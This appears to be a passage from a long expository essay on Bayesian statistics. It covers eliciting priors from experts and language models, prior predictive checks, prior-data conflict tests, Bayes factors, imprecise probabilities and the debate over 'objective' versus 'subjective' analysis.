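Goldstein describes a project with the telecommunications company BT, whose software testers knew a great deal about how their programs tended to fail. The researchers drew a network linking general causes of failure, such as wrongly removing leading zeros from a number, to types of test. They asked the testers how likely each cause was and how it would affect each test. They then used a computer to search for the set of tests that would leave the least chance of undetected faults if all of them succeeded. The search found 8 tests that were together more efficient than 233 designed by the testers, and suggested additional tests for parts of the program that the testers had missed.

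The testers supplied the knowledge but could not work out what it implied for hundreds of connected tests. But if the researchers measured efficiency by the probability of remaining faults, the comparison relied on the elicited beliefs it was meant to support.

In Goldstein's other example, an oil company needed a computer model of a field with 650 wells to reproduce the field's past output. The best previous match had taken someone a year. A Bayesian method that combined expert judgement with past data found a better one in 32 four-hour runs. The company's own measure provides an outside check, and by that measure the new match was four times as good. The runs were also chosen efficiently, so we can't credit the whole gain to the priors.

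Elicitation was much harder in Berger's study of vehicle fuel efficiency, which had about 3,000 parameters. Some had effectively no data, so his team elicited priors from engineers. The engineers knew statistics but still needed extensive training, and they were confused about things like what a positive correlation means. Their first distributions were so narrow that different experts' distributions almost never overlapped. This was evidence of overconfidence even though nobody knew the true values, because when two ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one must be wrong.

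Despite this effort, the team used formal priors for the vast majority of the parameters. Berger thinks experts' limited time is usually better spent on building the model. He also points out that experts have often seen the data already, which makes it hard to find out what they believed beforehand. He advises running the analysis with a formal prior first. If the data dominate, elicitation isn't needed. If the formal and elicited priors lead to different answers, the analyst should check that the difference comes from something the expert really believes and not from a curve chosen for convenience.

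These experiences are compatible. Even in the fuel study, Berger used elicitation for parameters with effectively no data. Goldstein chose his examples from problems so complicated that there is no obvious way to set up a more traditional analysis. He judges each case by its "pain to gain" ratio, and O'Hagan agrees that when data are strong, few or no parameters need formal elicitation.

### Why few analysts do it

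Mikkola and colleagues give three reasons why elicitation is rare in everyday Bayesian work. No single method is accurate and efficient for every model. The existing tools don't fit into the software analysts use to build models. Elicitation also has few famous successes to attract money and researchers. They say that this is their own assessment and that some of it lacks direct evidence.

Elicitation is technically hardest when a model has many parameters, because the joint prior must include how the parameters are related. For example, a doctor who learns that prevalence is high among the old may also expect it to be high among the young. Asking about every pair soon becomes impractical, since 5 parameters have 10 pairs and 100 have 4,950. O'Hagan suggests redefining the quantities so that they are independent. In the 2035 project, the number of illnesses was the population multiplied by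 the current rate and the change in the rate. Good data existed for the first two, so the experts had to judge only the change.

The Python package that Bockting and Bürkner released in 2025 addresses the technical and practical problems. The user specifies a model and the expert's answers, which can concern parameters, outcomes or both. The software then

1. starts with a trial prior and simulates parameters and data from it;
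2. calculates the answers that this prior implies, such as the quartiles of the outcome;
3. measures how far they are from the expert's answers;
4. adjusts the prior to reduce the difference, and repeats until it stops improving.

Bockting and Bürkner recommend running the search from several starting points, because many priors may fit equally well. If our doctor had given only her median of 0.20, for example, Beta(1, 3.1) would fit as well as Beta(5, 19), although it is worth only 4 observations. If the resulting priors vary this much, the expert can reject implausible ones or answer more questions. The package makes fitting easier but can't correct an overconfident answer.

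### Priors from language models

Language models offer a cheaper source of expertise, and researchers have tried using them in two ways. *LLM-BI* (2025) uses a model mainly to translate a user's beliefs from ordinary language into distributions that statistical software can read. Others treat the model as the expert and elicit information about the problem from it. That idea goes back at least to *LMPriors*, a 2022 paper by Kristy Choi and colleagues that *Large Language Bayes* (2025) cites.

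Riegler and Hellton (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, took the second approach with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They used a long prompt to ask each model to suggest priors, then to verify and reflect on its choices. The models gave both moderately and weakly informative priors. They could identify the direction of associations, but many of the moderately informative priors were too confident and agreed poorly with the data. Claude and Gemini did better than ChatGPT in both experiments, though the models date from mid-2025, so the ranking is probably out of date.

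Riegler and Hellton scored a prior by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of the estimate based on the data alone. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The table shows the divergence for three normal priors when the data alone give an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.1.

| Prior mean | Prior standard deviation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.0 |
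| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The first prior rightly scores badly, because it is confident and wrong. But the third gets a perfect score, although it only repeats the data. A cautious expert with no access to the data would be more likely to produce the second.

A language model may already have seen the data. Its training text can include public data sets and articles that analyse them, so a good score could reflect memory instead of general knowledge. Combining the third prior with the same data would count those data twice and shrink the standard error from 0.10 to 0.07 without any new information. The safest test uses data that were unpublished when the model was trained.

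The same caution applies to more favourable results. *LLM-BI* reports that an earlier study found priors from language models clearly improved predictions over uninformative priors in clinical problems with little data. A good prior should help most when data are scarce, but a result the language model had memorised would also have the most influence then.

A language model's prior can also contain biases from its training text. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) studies such biases by inferring the priors behind a model's answers. If a model's prior for a disease reflects how often people write about it, as *MoBayes* suggested, the error resembles that of a doctor who relies on memorable cases. An analyst could check for overconfidence with test questions like Cooke's, provided the answers became known only after the model's training ended.

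## Checking a prior against data and against other priors

An overconfident prior can look harmless until someone works out what it predicts. Analysts can simulate its predictions before they have any data, then compare them with the results.

### Simulating data from the prior

In a prior predictive check, the analyst

1. draws a value for every parameter from the prior;
2. uses those values to simulate a data set;
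3. repeats this many times;
4. asks whether real data could plausibly look like the simulated data.

The last step relies on knowledge of the subject, which *Principled Bayesian Workflow* calls domain expertise. The check is especially useful for logistic regression, because few people have a feel for the size of its coefficients. Suppose a doctor wants to predict infection from four characteristics, each measured in standard deviations from its average:

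log odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

To assume little in advance, the doctor gives each of the five coefficients a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. For a patient who is one standard deviation above average on all five predictors, the log odds are the sum of the coefficients, which has a standard deviation of 10 × √5, or 22.4. A probability of infection between 1% and 99% requires log odds between −4.6 and 4.6, a range with a prior probability of only 16%. Before seeing any data, she is therefore 84% sure that this patient's risk is below 1% or above 99%.

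| Prior standard deviation of each coefficient | Characteristics | Risk below 1% or above 99% | Risk below 10% or above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 84% | 92% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 4 | 4% | 33% |
| 1 | 15 | 25% | 58% |
| 0.81 | 4 | 1% | 23% |

The figure of 0.81 comes from *Logistic regression models*, in which Newman, Villa and King (2025) looked for normal priors that give the predicted probability a roughly flat distribution. With p standardised predictors, each coefficient should have a variance of π²/(3(p + 1)). Wide priors on the coefficients produce a prior on the probability that is high at both ends and low in the middle, which they call a "bathtub". A very wide normal prior is nearly flat over the log odds, and Jaynes derived a flat distribution over the log odds to represent complete ignorance of a proportion.

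Adding predictors can have a similar effect to widening the priors. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), by Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues, simulates data sets of 100 observations with 2, 4 and 15 yes-or-no predictors and a prior standard deviation of 1 for each coefficient. As the number of predictors grows, the simulated share of positive outcomes concentrates near 0 and 1. But in the Melbourne antibody survey, extra characteristics pushed the implied prevalence towards the middle, so simulating the effect is safer than guessing it.

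These problems can remain even after a model is fitted to data. Newman and colleagues cite an ecological example in which two mathematically equivalent versions of a model, fitted to about 30 observations, gave estimates of 0.30 and 0.67 for the same probability.

A prior predictive check uses only simulated data, so it doesn't use the real data twice. That advantage disappears if the analyst has already seen the real data and uses it to judge whether the simulations are plausible. The check also needs a proper prior, because it is impossible to sample from an improper one.

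### Weakly informative priors

A prior can avoid absurd predictions by using a little general knowledge. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues, 2008) starts from the observation that real effects tend to fall within a limited range. A change of 5 in the log odds moves a probability from about 0.01 to 0.50, or from 0.50 to 0.99. A change of 10 moves it from about 0.01 to 0.99, which a single predictor rarely does. This knowledge applies to regressions in general, so an analyst can use it without knowing anything about the disease being studied.

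They first put the predictors on a common scale, so that the coefficient of a yes-or-no predictor compares the two groups and the coefficient of a measurement compares people two standard deviations apart. Each coefficient gets a Cauchy prior centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5. The constant b₀ gets a wider one, with a scale of 10, because some outcomes are very rare.

Such a prior is most useful when a predictor separates the outcomes perfectly. Suppose we know that half of unvaccinated people become infected, and none of 10 vaccinated people do. The likelihood is highest when the vaccine's coefficient is minus infinity, and a flat prior on the coefficient gives an improper posterior. Another weakly informative prior, the log-F(m, m), makes the calculation easy because here it amounts to adding m/2 infected and m/2 uninfected people to the vaccinated group. *Progression to the mean* (2026)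 proposes the log-F prior for clinical prediction models and credits it to Greenland and Mansournia.

| m | 95% prior range for the odds ratio | Estimated odds ratio, 0 infected in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/648 to 648 | 1/21 |
| 2 | 1/39 to 39 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 1/7.1 to 7.1 | 1/5 |

All three priors give a usable answer, but the estimates differ by a factor of four. The data show only that the vaccine works well, so the estimate of how well it works depends on the prior.

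The 2008 default would do badly in a prior predictive check. The Cauchy prior gives a 16% probability to coefficients above 10 or below −10, and the prior on the constant gives a 73% probability to an average person's risk being below 1% or above 99%. Gelman and his co-authors chose the Cauchy because they expected many small effects and a few large ones, and it predicted better than normal priors across a collection of data sets. The data usually determine the constant well, so its implausible prior often has little effect, but it could matter in a small study.

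Whether a prior is weak depends on the model. In Gelman's general advice, listed by Healthcare Economist, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 10 is very weak and one with a standard deviation of 1 is a generic weakly informative prior, if the parameters are on a scale of about one unit. In the doctor's regression, the supposedly very weak prior produced extreme predictions. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue for this reason in *The prior can generally only be understood* that we can judge a prior's influence only together with the likelihood.

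### A test for prior-data conflict

Once the data are in, an analyst can test for prior-data conflict. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, first reduce the data to a summary T that keeps only what the likelihood depends on (a minimal sufficient statistic). For infections in a sample of fixed size, T is the number infected. The prior then gives each possible value t the probability

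m(t) = ∫ P(t | θ) × prior(θ) dθ

The test result, P, is the total probability of all values that are no more probable than the observed one. A small P indicates a conflict. Evans and Moshonov use a sample of 10 and a Beta(5, 20) prior, which is almost the same as the Beta(5, 19) elicited from the doctor in the last section.

| Number infected | Probability under the prior | P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.153 | 0.31 |
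| 1 | 0.263 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.254 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.014 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

(Their article gives 0.737 for one infection, but their formula gives that value for two.) At the conventional 5% level, six or more infections would count as a conflict.

The test ignores the order of the results because order has no bearing on whether the prior for θ is right, but the order may show that the model is wrong. Gelman and Hennig imagine a sequence of twenty 0s, then twenty 1s, then ten more 0s. Twenty 1s in 50 results might agree well with the prior, but nobody who saw the sequence would still regard the observations as exchangeable. Evans and Moshonov therefore advise checking the model first and testing the prior only if the model passes. An earlier test, which George Box proposed in 1980, used the full data and so tested the model and the prior together.

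With a flat prior and a sample of 10, all eleven possible counts are equally probable, so P is always 1. Evans and Moshonov suggest that a noninformative prior should never be able to conflict with the data. By that standard, the flat prior is noninformative only under some sampling plans. If the doctor tests people until she finds a third infection, P is 3 divided by the number tested, so P is 0.01 if she needs 300 tests. If she had instead planned 300 tests and found three infections, P would have been 1, although the posterior would be the same.

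For continuous measurements, the result can also depend on which of several equivalent summaries the analyst uses, as *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) points out. *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences* (2016) avoids this dependence by measuring how far the posterior is from the prior.

Evans and Moshonov think it is hard to justify adjusting a prior just to remove a conflict with the data, and they would rather collect more data. After 9 infections in 10 tests, the most probable value of θ is 0.39 under Beta(5, 20) and 0.90 under the flat prior. If the infected share stayed at 90%, the gap would shrink to 0.016 after 1,000 tests, and the conflict would hardly matter. When no more data can be collected, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) suggests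 switching to a weaker version of the same prior. The mixture priors used in drug trials make a similar adjustment automatically.

### Scoring rival priors

The test checks one prior at a time. To compare two priors, we can compare the probabilities they gave the observed data. If 2 of 10 people are infected, that probability is 0.254 under Beta(5, 20) and 0.091 under the flat prior, a ratio of 2.8 in favor of Beta(5, 20). If 9 are infected, the ratio favors the flat prior by more than 800. These ratios are Bayes factors, like the one that compared guessing with ability for Joan's tea tasting.

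In Bayesian Spectacles' *How to Evaluate a Subjective Prior Objectively*, Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers apply this to an experiment by nine-year-old Emily Rosa. She tested 15 practitioners of therapeutic touch, who claim to feel a human energy field. Each practitioner put both hands through a screen and guessed which one she was holding her own hand above. Together they were right 70 times out of 150.

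| Prior for the success rate | How many times better "exactly 0.5" predicted the result |
|---|---|
| Conservative believer: Beta(10, 10), values above 0.5 only | 5.0 |
| "Martian": flat from 0 to 1 | 7.1 |
| Optimistic believer: Beta(7, 3), values above 0.5 only | 26.2 |

We can compare the believers with each other by dividing one's figure by another's, and the conservative prior beat the optimistic one by a factor of 5.3. About four fifths of the Martian's score comes from success rates below 0.5, which no energy field would explain. If we restrict the Martian's flat prior to values above 0.5, pure guessing beats it by a factor of about 17.

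These scores are very sensitive to a prior's width. Suppose a trial estimates that a drug lowers blood pressure by 4 points, with a standard error of 2. The next table compares normal priors centred on zero with the hypothesis that the drug has exactly no effect.

| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean effect | Bayes factor in favour of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.72 |
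| 200 | 4.0 | 0.074 |
| 2,000 | 4.0 | 0.0074 |

The last three priors give almost the same estimate, but their scores differ by a factor of nearly 100. A prior with a standard deviation of 2,000 puts nearly all its probability on effects that no drug could have, so it gives very little to results near 4. Someone who chose it to be cautious would conclude that the trial favours "no effect" by 135 to 1. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns more generally that a diffuse prior can avoid conflict with the data while biasing the analysis.

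More data do not always settle which prior is better. The statistician Christian Robert has pointed out that the Bayes factor between two continuous priors approaches a limit as the data grow. If the true prevalence is 0.20, for example, even a million tests would favour Beta(20, 80) over the flat prior by a factor of only about 10. The tests measure the town's prevalence very precisely, but they provide only one value for judging a whole distribution. Priors for many similar cases, such as those based on thousands of Cochrane trials, can be checked much more rigorously.

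Robert also objects to choosing the prior with the best score and then analysing the same data with it, because this uses the data twice. Gronau and Wagenmakers agree, and recommend only comparing the priors.

### Can a subjectivist change a prior?

Gelman and Hennig argue that data can't falsify a subjective Bayesian's prior, because the person must fix it before seeing the data and it expresses a belief rather than a testable claim about future observations. Someone who had judged a sequence of 0s and 1s exchangeable would have to keep that judgement even if it showed an obvious pattern. In the published discussion of their paper, Wagenmakers replied that a prior and a likelihood together make predictions, which Bayes factors can score. He added that a subjective Bayesian can switch models unless they initially gave all the others zero probability.

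The reply shows that we can test a prior as a forecast. It doesn't show that the prior misstated someone's belief, because a person can sincerely hold a belief that predicts badly. Methods of elicitation also differ in whether they aim for priors that are faithful to a person's beliefs or priors that are accurate.

Changing a prior after a prior predictive check doesn't seriously break coherence, because the analyst has only learned what the prior implied and hasn't yet seen the data. Changing it after seeing the data is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that updating by Bayes' theorem preserves the ratios between credences in possibilities that fit the evidence, and a new prior changes those ratios.

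Suppose a doctor with the prior Beta(5, 20) finds 9 infections in 10 patients. Bayes' theorem gives an estimate of 14/35, or 0.40. If she switches to a flat prior, the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. If she had announced this switch in advance while betting according to Beta(5, 20), a bookmaker could have exploited her. But she could have reached nearly the same answer coherently by starting with a 95% weight on Beta(5, 20) and 5% on the flat prior. The data would then have reduced the weight on Beta(5, 20) to 2% and given an estimate of 0.82.

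Wagenmakers's reply works for alternatives that people think of in advance, but nobody can list every pattern that might make them abandon exchangeability. An analyst who thinks of an alternative only after seeing the data did not assign it a weight beforehand, and may choose one to fit the data. The statistician Philip Dawid suggested in 1982 that Bayesians whose forecasts were badly calibrated should adjust their future priors, even if this violates coherence. Gelman and Hennig defend revising models, including their priors, when they fail a check. In their reply to the discussion, they quote Gelman's earlier "admission of philosophical incoherence" and his view that no coherent alternative exists. Evans and Moshonov more modestly advise analysts to tell readers about a conflict and its effects even if they keep the prior, so that someone who never shared the prior can judge the result.

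### Carrying many priors through the calculation

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with several reasonable priors, as the FDA asks companies to do. The agency also wants a trial's final report to show the results with different amounts of borrowing. An analyst who tries only three or four priors may miss one that would change the conclusion, either by accident or by deliberately leaving it out.

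In a robust Bayesian analysis, the analyst instead defines a set of priors, updates each one by Bayes' theorem and reports the range of answers. Suppose doctors agree only that the prior mean for a town's prevalence should be between 0.10 and 0.30, and that their knowledge should count as much as 5 to 50 observations. The set then contains every beta distribution that satisfies both conditions.

| Data | Lowest and highest posterior mean |
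|---|---|
| None | 0.10–0.30 |
| 2 infected in 10 | 0.12–0.28 |
| 9 infected in 10 | 0.23–0.70 |
| 900 infected in 1,000 | 0.86–0.90 |

Two infections in 10 narrow the range slightly, but nine widen it because the doctors then disagree about whether to trust their earlier knowledge or the new results. A single prior would not show this disagreement. With Beta(20, 80), for example, the posterior standard deviation would be about 0.04 after either result.

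### Keynes's two urns

Some philosophers and statisticians think that even one person should have a set of priors rather than a single prior. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared an urn containing equal numbers of black and white balls with one containing them in unknown proportions. The probability of drawing a white ball seems to be 1/2 for both, but Keynes noted that the evidence for this has more weight for the first urn.

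A single prior can represent part of the difference. If we draw a white ball and put it back, the probability that the next ball is white stays at 1/2 for the first urn. For the second, it rises to about 2/3 if we began with a flat prior over the proportion of white balls. But that prior also assigns a 50% probability to between a quarter and three quarters of the balls being white, and nothing we know about the urn supports that figure.

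The statistician Peter Walley, in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), and James Joyce, who devised the accuracy argument for coherence, defend credences that are no more definite than the evidence, so a person may have a range of credences instead of a single number. Walley interprets the ends of the range as prices. Someone whose credence in a white ball ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 will buy a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is white for up to $30, and will sell one for $70 or more. Between those prices, they need not do either. For the first urn, both prices are $50.

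A common objection is that the ranges are often too wide to use. If a doctor knows only that a disease's prevalence is between 1% and 20%, a positive test result with a likelihood ratio of 18 gives a probability of disease between 15% and 82%. If she treats patients whose probability exceeds 50%, she can't use this range to decide whether to treat. Defenders can reasonably reply that she should find out more about the prevalence, but she may have to decide today, and then she needs another rule, such as avoiding the worst outcome.

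If the set of priors is too wide, data can't narrow the range of posteriors. If the doctor's prior could be anything strictly between 0 and 1, so could her posterior, even after ten positive results, because for every posterior there is some prior that leads to it. If we allow every beta prior for the second urn, then for any number of draws, some will be so firm that the draws hardly move them. Walley later suggested limiting the set to priors worth one or two observations. With a limit of two, 3 white balls in 10 draws give a range of 0.25 to 0.42, and 300 in 1,000 give 0.299 to 0.301. The answers converge, much as two doctors' opinions do when they share evidence, but only because the analyst excluded firm priors. Choosing one observation or two is as debatable as choosing between the flat and Jeffreys priors.

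Roger White objected in 2010 that evidence can even turn a definite credence into a vague one. Suppose you learn that "a fair coin landed heads" and an unrelated claim F are either both true or both false. If your credence in F ranged from 0 to 1, your credence in heads changes from 1/2 to that same range. The same happens if you learn that exactly one of them is true. You therefore know beforehand that you will have no definite opinion about the coin, whichever of the two you learn.

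Joyce accepts this result because the new information ties the coin to something you know nothing about. A person with a single prior avoids the problem only because they start with a definite credence in F.

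## What "objective" should mean: the argument among statisticians

Most analysts report one posterior rather than a set, and readers want to know how far they can trust it. Many Bayesians call an analysis objective when its prior comes from a formal rule. In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a debate about whether they should. Berger's paper defended the name, Goldstein's argued for subjective analysis, and eight other statisticians commented on both.

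### Berger's four aims

Berger noted that objective Bayesians do not agree on what they are trying to achieve. He described four possible aims:

1. a completely coherent method for learning from data, which Jeffreys and Jaynes wanted;
2. the best way to describe the uncertainty in one well-defined problem, such as estimating a correlation, even if the method isn't coherent in general;
3. a convention that statisticians agree to follow when people require objectivity;
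4. a collection of useful techniques with no common principle.

Berger thinks complete coherence is unattainable. He believes statisticians can often find a best method for a well-defined problem and should then use it, and he particularly likes reference priors for this. When choosing between models, the best they can usually hope for is a convention. Few Bayesians who have analysed much data would deny that the techniques are at least useful.

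### Keeping opinion apart from data

Scientists often consult statisticians because they want an impartial check on their findings, so Berger expects them to resist a method that builds in somebody's opinions. Drug regulators have a further reason for caution, because most of the scientists in a trial work for the company that wants to sell the drug. In the fuel efficiency study, Berger's team used formal priors for the most politically contentious parameters. However, he thinks subjective analysis is arguably essential when regulating medical devices.

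In his *Rejoinder* to the comments, Berger extends the argument to courts. As he understands US law, an expert witness may not tell a jury the probability that a defendant is guilty but may present the strength of the evidence, for instance as a Bayes factor. Jurors can then supply their own priors. He would still let the expert use a scientifically established prior, such as the known distribution of a genetic trait in a population.

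This works well for a diagnostic test of known accuracy, where a doctor can report the likelihood ratio of 18 and leave the prior to others. It is harder when the Bayes factor itself depends on a prior. Harry's nine correct forecasts favour real ability over guessing by a factor of 18.5 if success rates from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, but by a factor of only 5 if the range stops at 0.7. Berger admits that complete separation is impossible here, and says objective Bayesians try to develop at least a conventional Bayes factor.

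### The model is a judgement too

Berger also concedes that no analysis is truly objective. Building a model takes many subjective choices, which typically affect the answer much more than the prior does. He leaves models out of the debate because scientists have long used them successfully and regard them as testable, though he calls it debatable whether these reasons are good enough.

Fienberg thinks statisticians should worry more about the likelihood, which is as subjective as the prior. His example is Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace's 1964 study of who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers, essays that argued for adopting the US Constitution. Their posterior odds for several papers shifted when they replaced a Poisson model of word counts with a negative binomial model. The Poisson model gives each writer a fixed rate for each word, whereas the negative binomial lets the rate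 vary from paper to paper.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose one writer uses a certain word 6 times per paper on average, another uses it once, and a disputed paper doesn't contain it. Under the Poisson model, the word's absence favours the second writer by 148 to 1. If each writer's rate varies between papers with a standard deviation of about 70% of its average, the negative binomial model gives only 7 to 1. Changing the model divides the odds by 21, while lowering the second writer's prior probability from 1/2 to 1/4 divides them by 3.

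Fienberg doesn't think the prior is always the smaller problem. In the 1960s and 1970s, the television network NBC used a Bayesian model on election nights and chose among several priors, based on past elections, as results came in. In close elections this choice was often crucial.

### Stating judgements openly

Goldstein (2006), in *Subjectivity and objectivity in Bayesian statistics*, accepts formal priors as a convenience when data are plentiful but objects to calling them objective. In ordinary use, an objective judgement rests on evidence that would compel any rational person. He would therefore apply the word to conclusions that hold under any reasonable prior, however the analyst chose the prior. By that standard, he sees no objective answer to whether Harry has ESP. Someone who uses a noninformative prior is answering an easier question, perhaps what a stranger newly arrived on this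 planet would conclude.

Berger argued that no name other than "objective" would carry as much weight outside statistics. Goldstein replied that a money-back guarantee also carries weight until a customer tries to claim the refund. He prefers to call the approach "formal Bayes".

Goldstein uses the trial of a mother wrongly jailed for murdering her two baby sons to show what can happen when people treat a calculation as neutral fact. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of two cot deaths in such a family was one in 73 million. The figure apparently came from squaring the chance of one such death, about 1 in 8,500, which is correct only if the deaths are independent. If a family that had already lost one baby had a 1 in 100 chance of losing another, the figure would be 1 in 850,000. A noninformative prior for the chance of a single death would not correct the assumption of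 independence. Goldstein fears that a more sophisticated "objective" analysis could contain essentially the same error in a form much harder to detect.

Kadane (2006), in *Is “Objective Bayesian Analysis” objective, Bayesian, or wise?*, argues that the label "objective" lets analysts avoid work they owe their readers. Analysts who admit that a model is personal have to persuade readers that its assumptions are reasonable, but those who claim objectivity try to "coerce" readers into agreeing. Berger answers that readers can rarely check a subjective prior, because a good elicitation often takes an enormous amount of discussion, which published studies describe only briefly. Readers can quickly recognise a formal prior that other statisticians have already studied. The UK project on long-term illness partly supports him, since its written record omitted the experts' reasons for the low probability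 they agreed on. But better records would fix that problem without discarding what the experts knew.

O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", a phrase he admitted was perhaps inflammatory. But he considers weakly informative priors essential in practice and thinks Berger greatly overstates their role. Berger replied that some analysts call themselves subjectivists and then use vague priors that specialists know to be terrible, so that the label protects them from criticism. In *Jim Berger on Jim Berger* (2011), he adds that people confuse proper priors with subjective ones and wrongly presume that any weakly informative proper prior is safe. Senn (2008), in *Comment on article by Gelman*, objects to mixing Jeffreys's approach with subjective theory and points out that using a prior distribution does not make an analyst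 coherent in Savage's sense.

### How much is at stake in practice

In *Kinds of Bayesians*, Kass (2006) thinks Berger and Goldstein would very probably reach similar conclusions from the same data. To find where they differ, he wrote nine questions for Bayesians. One asks whether an analysis with a formal prior represents what any reasonable person ought to think after a careful study. Kass would be reluctant to report a posterior unless the data outweighed all the relevant priors. Goldstein agrees that formal priors have no special status when the data do not outweigh the relevant priors. Berger considers Kass's position too limiting, and says he would be very comfortable with the formal answer even for some problems with a single observation.

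Suppose a doctor takes one blood pressure reading of 150 from a new patient, and such readings vary around a person's true average with a standard deviation of 10. A flat prior gives an estimate of 150, with a 95% interval from 130 to 170. If the doctor also uses the fact that her patients average 120 with a standard deviation of 15, the estimate falls to 141 and the interval runs from 125 to 157. She should use the second estimate to treat the patient. A colleague who wants to combine the reading with other information needs the first, because the second already includes information about the doctor's other patients. Calling the first analysis objective could lead somebody to use it to treat the patient.

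Draper (2006), in *Coherence and calibration*, wants Bayesian analyses judged partly by their predictions. A coherent analyst can hold a strong prior that is badly wrong about the world, so Draper also asks for calibration. For example, events the analyst gives a 90% probability should happen about 90% of the time.

He describes a Scottish trial, published in 1992, in which general practitioners gave a clot-dissolving drug to heart attack patients at home. The trial had 311 patients and reported a death rate 49% lower in the treated group. Stuart Pocock and David Spiegelhalter combined this result with a prior based on trials of similar drugs, and predicted that later research would show a reduction of about 27%. A meta-analysis in 2000 estimated the reduction at about 17%. A noninformative prior would have left the estimate near 49%.

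Draper chose this example knowing how it ended, so it can't show that informative priors usually predict better. He accepts that formal priors can predict well when the analyst judges future cases to be exchangeable with the data. He points out that this judgement is subjective, because nobody has seen the future cases.

Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is objective*, would call a Bayesian procedure objective if it has good frequentist properties, such as correct coverage. In reply, Goldstein imagines a drug that passes a frequentist test although a careful Bayesian analysis suggests it is very dangerous, because similar drugs have had bad effects. He doubts a regulator would license it on the grounds that other decisions would balance out the likely mistake. Berger considers correct coverage very desirable but wouldn't require it, since in some problems a procedure can guarantee 95%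 coverage only by sometimes giving an interval that contains every possible value.

### Replacing the two words

The meanings of "subjective" and "objective" have changed. Marc Vandemeulebroecke, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, notes that in medieval philosophy a thing's "subjective" being was how it really is, and its "objective" being was how someone observes or thinks of it. The words took on roughly their modern meanings in the eighteenth century.

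Gelman and Hennig propose avoiding the words "objective" and "subjective" wherever possible and instead naming the specific qualities people want from an analysis. They associate objectivity with transparency, consensus, impartiality and correspondence to observable reality, and subjectivity with awareness of multiple perspectives and of context dependence. They associate stability with both. One analysis can have all of these qualities because, unlike "objective" and "subjective", they are not opposites.

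Gelman and Hennig apply the list to a model of a drug for vision problems. With the first, weaker priors, the computation kept going to parameter values that made no scientific sense. The team therefore used more informative priors and wrote a note explaining each one.

| Quality | What it asks of the analyst | Priors in the eye drug model |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain definitions, reasons and assumptions | A note gives the origin of each prior |
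| Consensus | Take account of existing knowledge and accepted rules | Some priors use published trials of other drugs for the disease |
| Impartiality | Consider competing views and remove bias | The team still has to compare priors based on other information |
| Correspondence to observable reality | Connect the model to observations that could test it | The team checks the model against outside data |
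| Multiple perspectives | Recognise that other people have different information | The statisticians draw on what pharmacologists know |
| Context dependence | Explain how the aim affects the choices | The aim is to compare doses of this drug |
| Stability | See whether other reasonable choices change the result | The team has not examined this thoroughly |

The team expected the patients' average visual acuity before treatment to be near 50, so they gave the logarithm of the average divided by 50 a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. They explained in the note that they were "pretty sure" the average was between 40 and 60. Readers can check this against the prior, which gives that range a probability of only 69%. For another parameter, the team used a standard deviation of 2 on the logarithmic scale, which allows values up to about 50 times larger or smaller than the central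 one. The only reason they gave for this choice was "that's what we were given earlier".

Gelman and Hennig call such notes painfully honest and don't present them as best practice. But readers can tell from the notes which priors have a source, and they couldn't tell that from the label "subjective".

The list also helps compare the two priors for a town's prevalence. People who disagree about whether Beta(1, 1) or Beta(20, 80) is objective could agree that Beta(1, 1) is more impartial and that Beta(20, 80), if it comes from good records, corresponds better to observable reality.

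### Objections to the proposal

In the published discussion, Christian Robert agreed that all statistical methods require users to make choices, but he called the proposal far too idealistic. He said that most people who use statistics either don't notice their assumptions or feel no need to justify them, and that journals outside the field almost never ask statisticians to review papers. He also doubted that consensus is a necessary virtue. Gelman and Hennig admit that consensus can conflict with awareness of multiple perspectives, and that dissent is essential to progress.

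The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay objected that describing the dispute in finer terms doesn't resolve it. This is true of the disagreement over whether rationality permits more than one prior, which remains no matter how carefully people document their choices. The proposal is more helpful in disputes that arise because people use "objective" in different senses.

Some discussants wanted to change the list. Michael Betancourt could not see how to separate consensus and impartiality from the acknowledgement of perspectives and context, and suggested replacing all four with a single requirement to consider as much external information as possible. Richard Morey argued that analysts shouldn't value stability for its own sake, because a good method responds to some differences and ignores others. With the prior Beta(20, 80), for example, the estimated prevalence is 0.20 after 2 infections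 in 10 tests and 0.26 after 9 in 10. Few doctors would want an estimate this stable when the results differ so much.

Vandemeulebroecke welcomed the proposal but worried that seven ideas are a lot to ask of everyday users. He also pointed out that drug companies must confirm their findings in trials with a fixed plan and a controlled error rate, so they have less freedom to revise a prior when the data arrive. They can still document the prior thoroughly in advance, as the FDA now asks. But suppose two teams document their priors equally well, and the same trial gives a 98% probability of benefit under one prior and 94% under the other. A regulator who requires 97.5% then has to decide which prior has better support.
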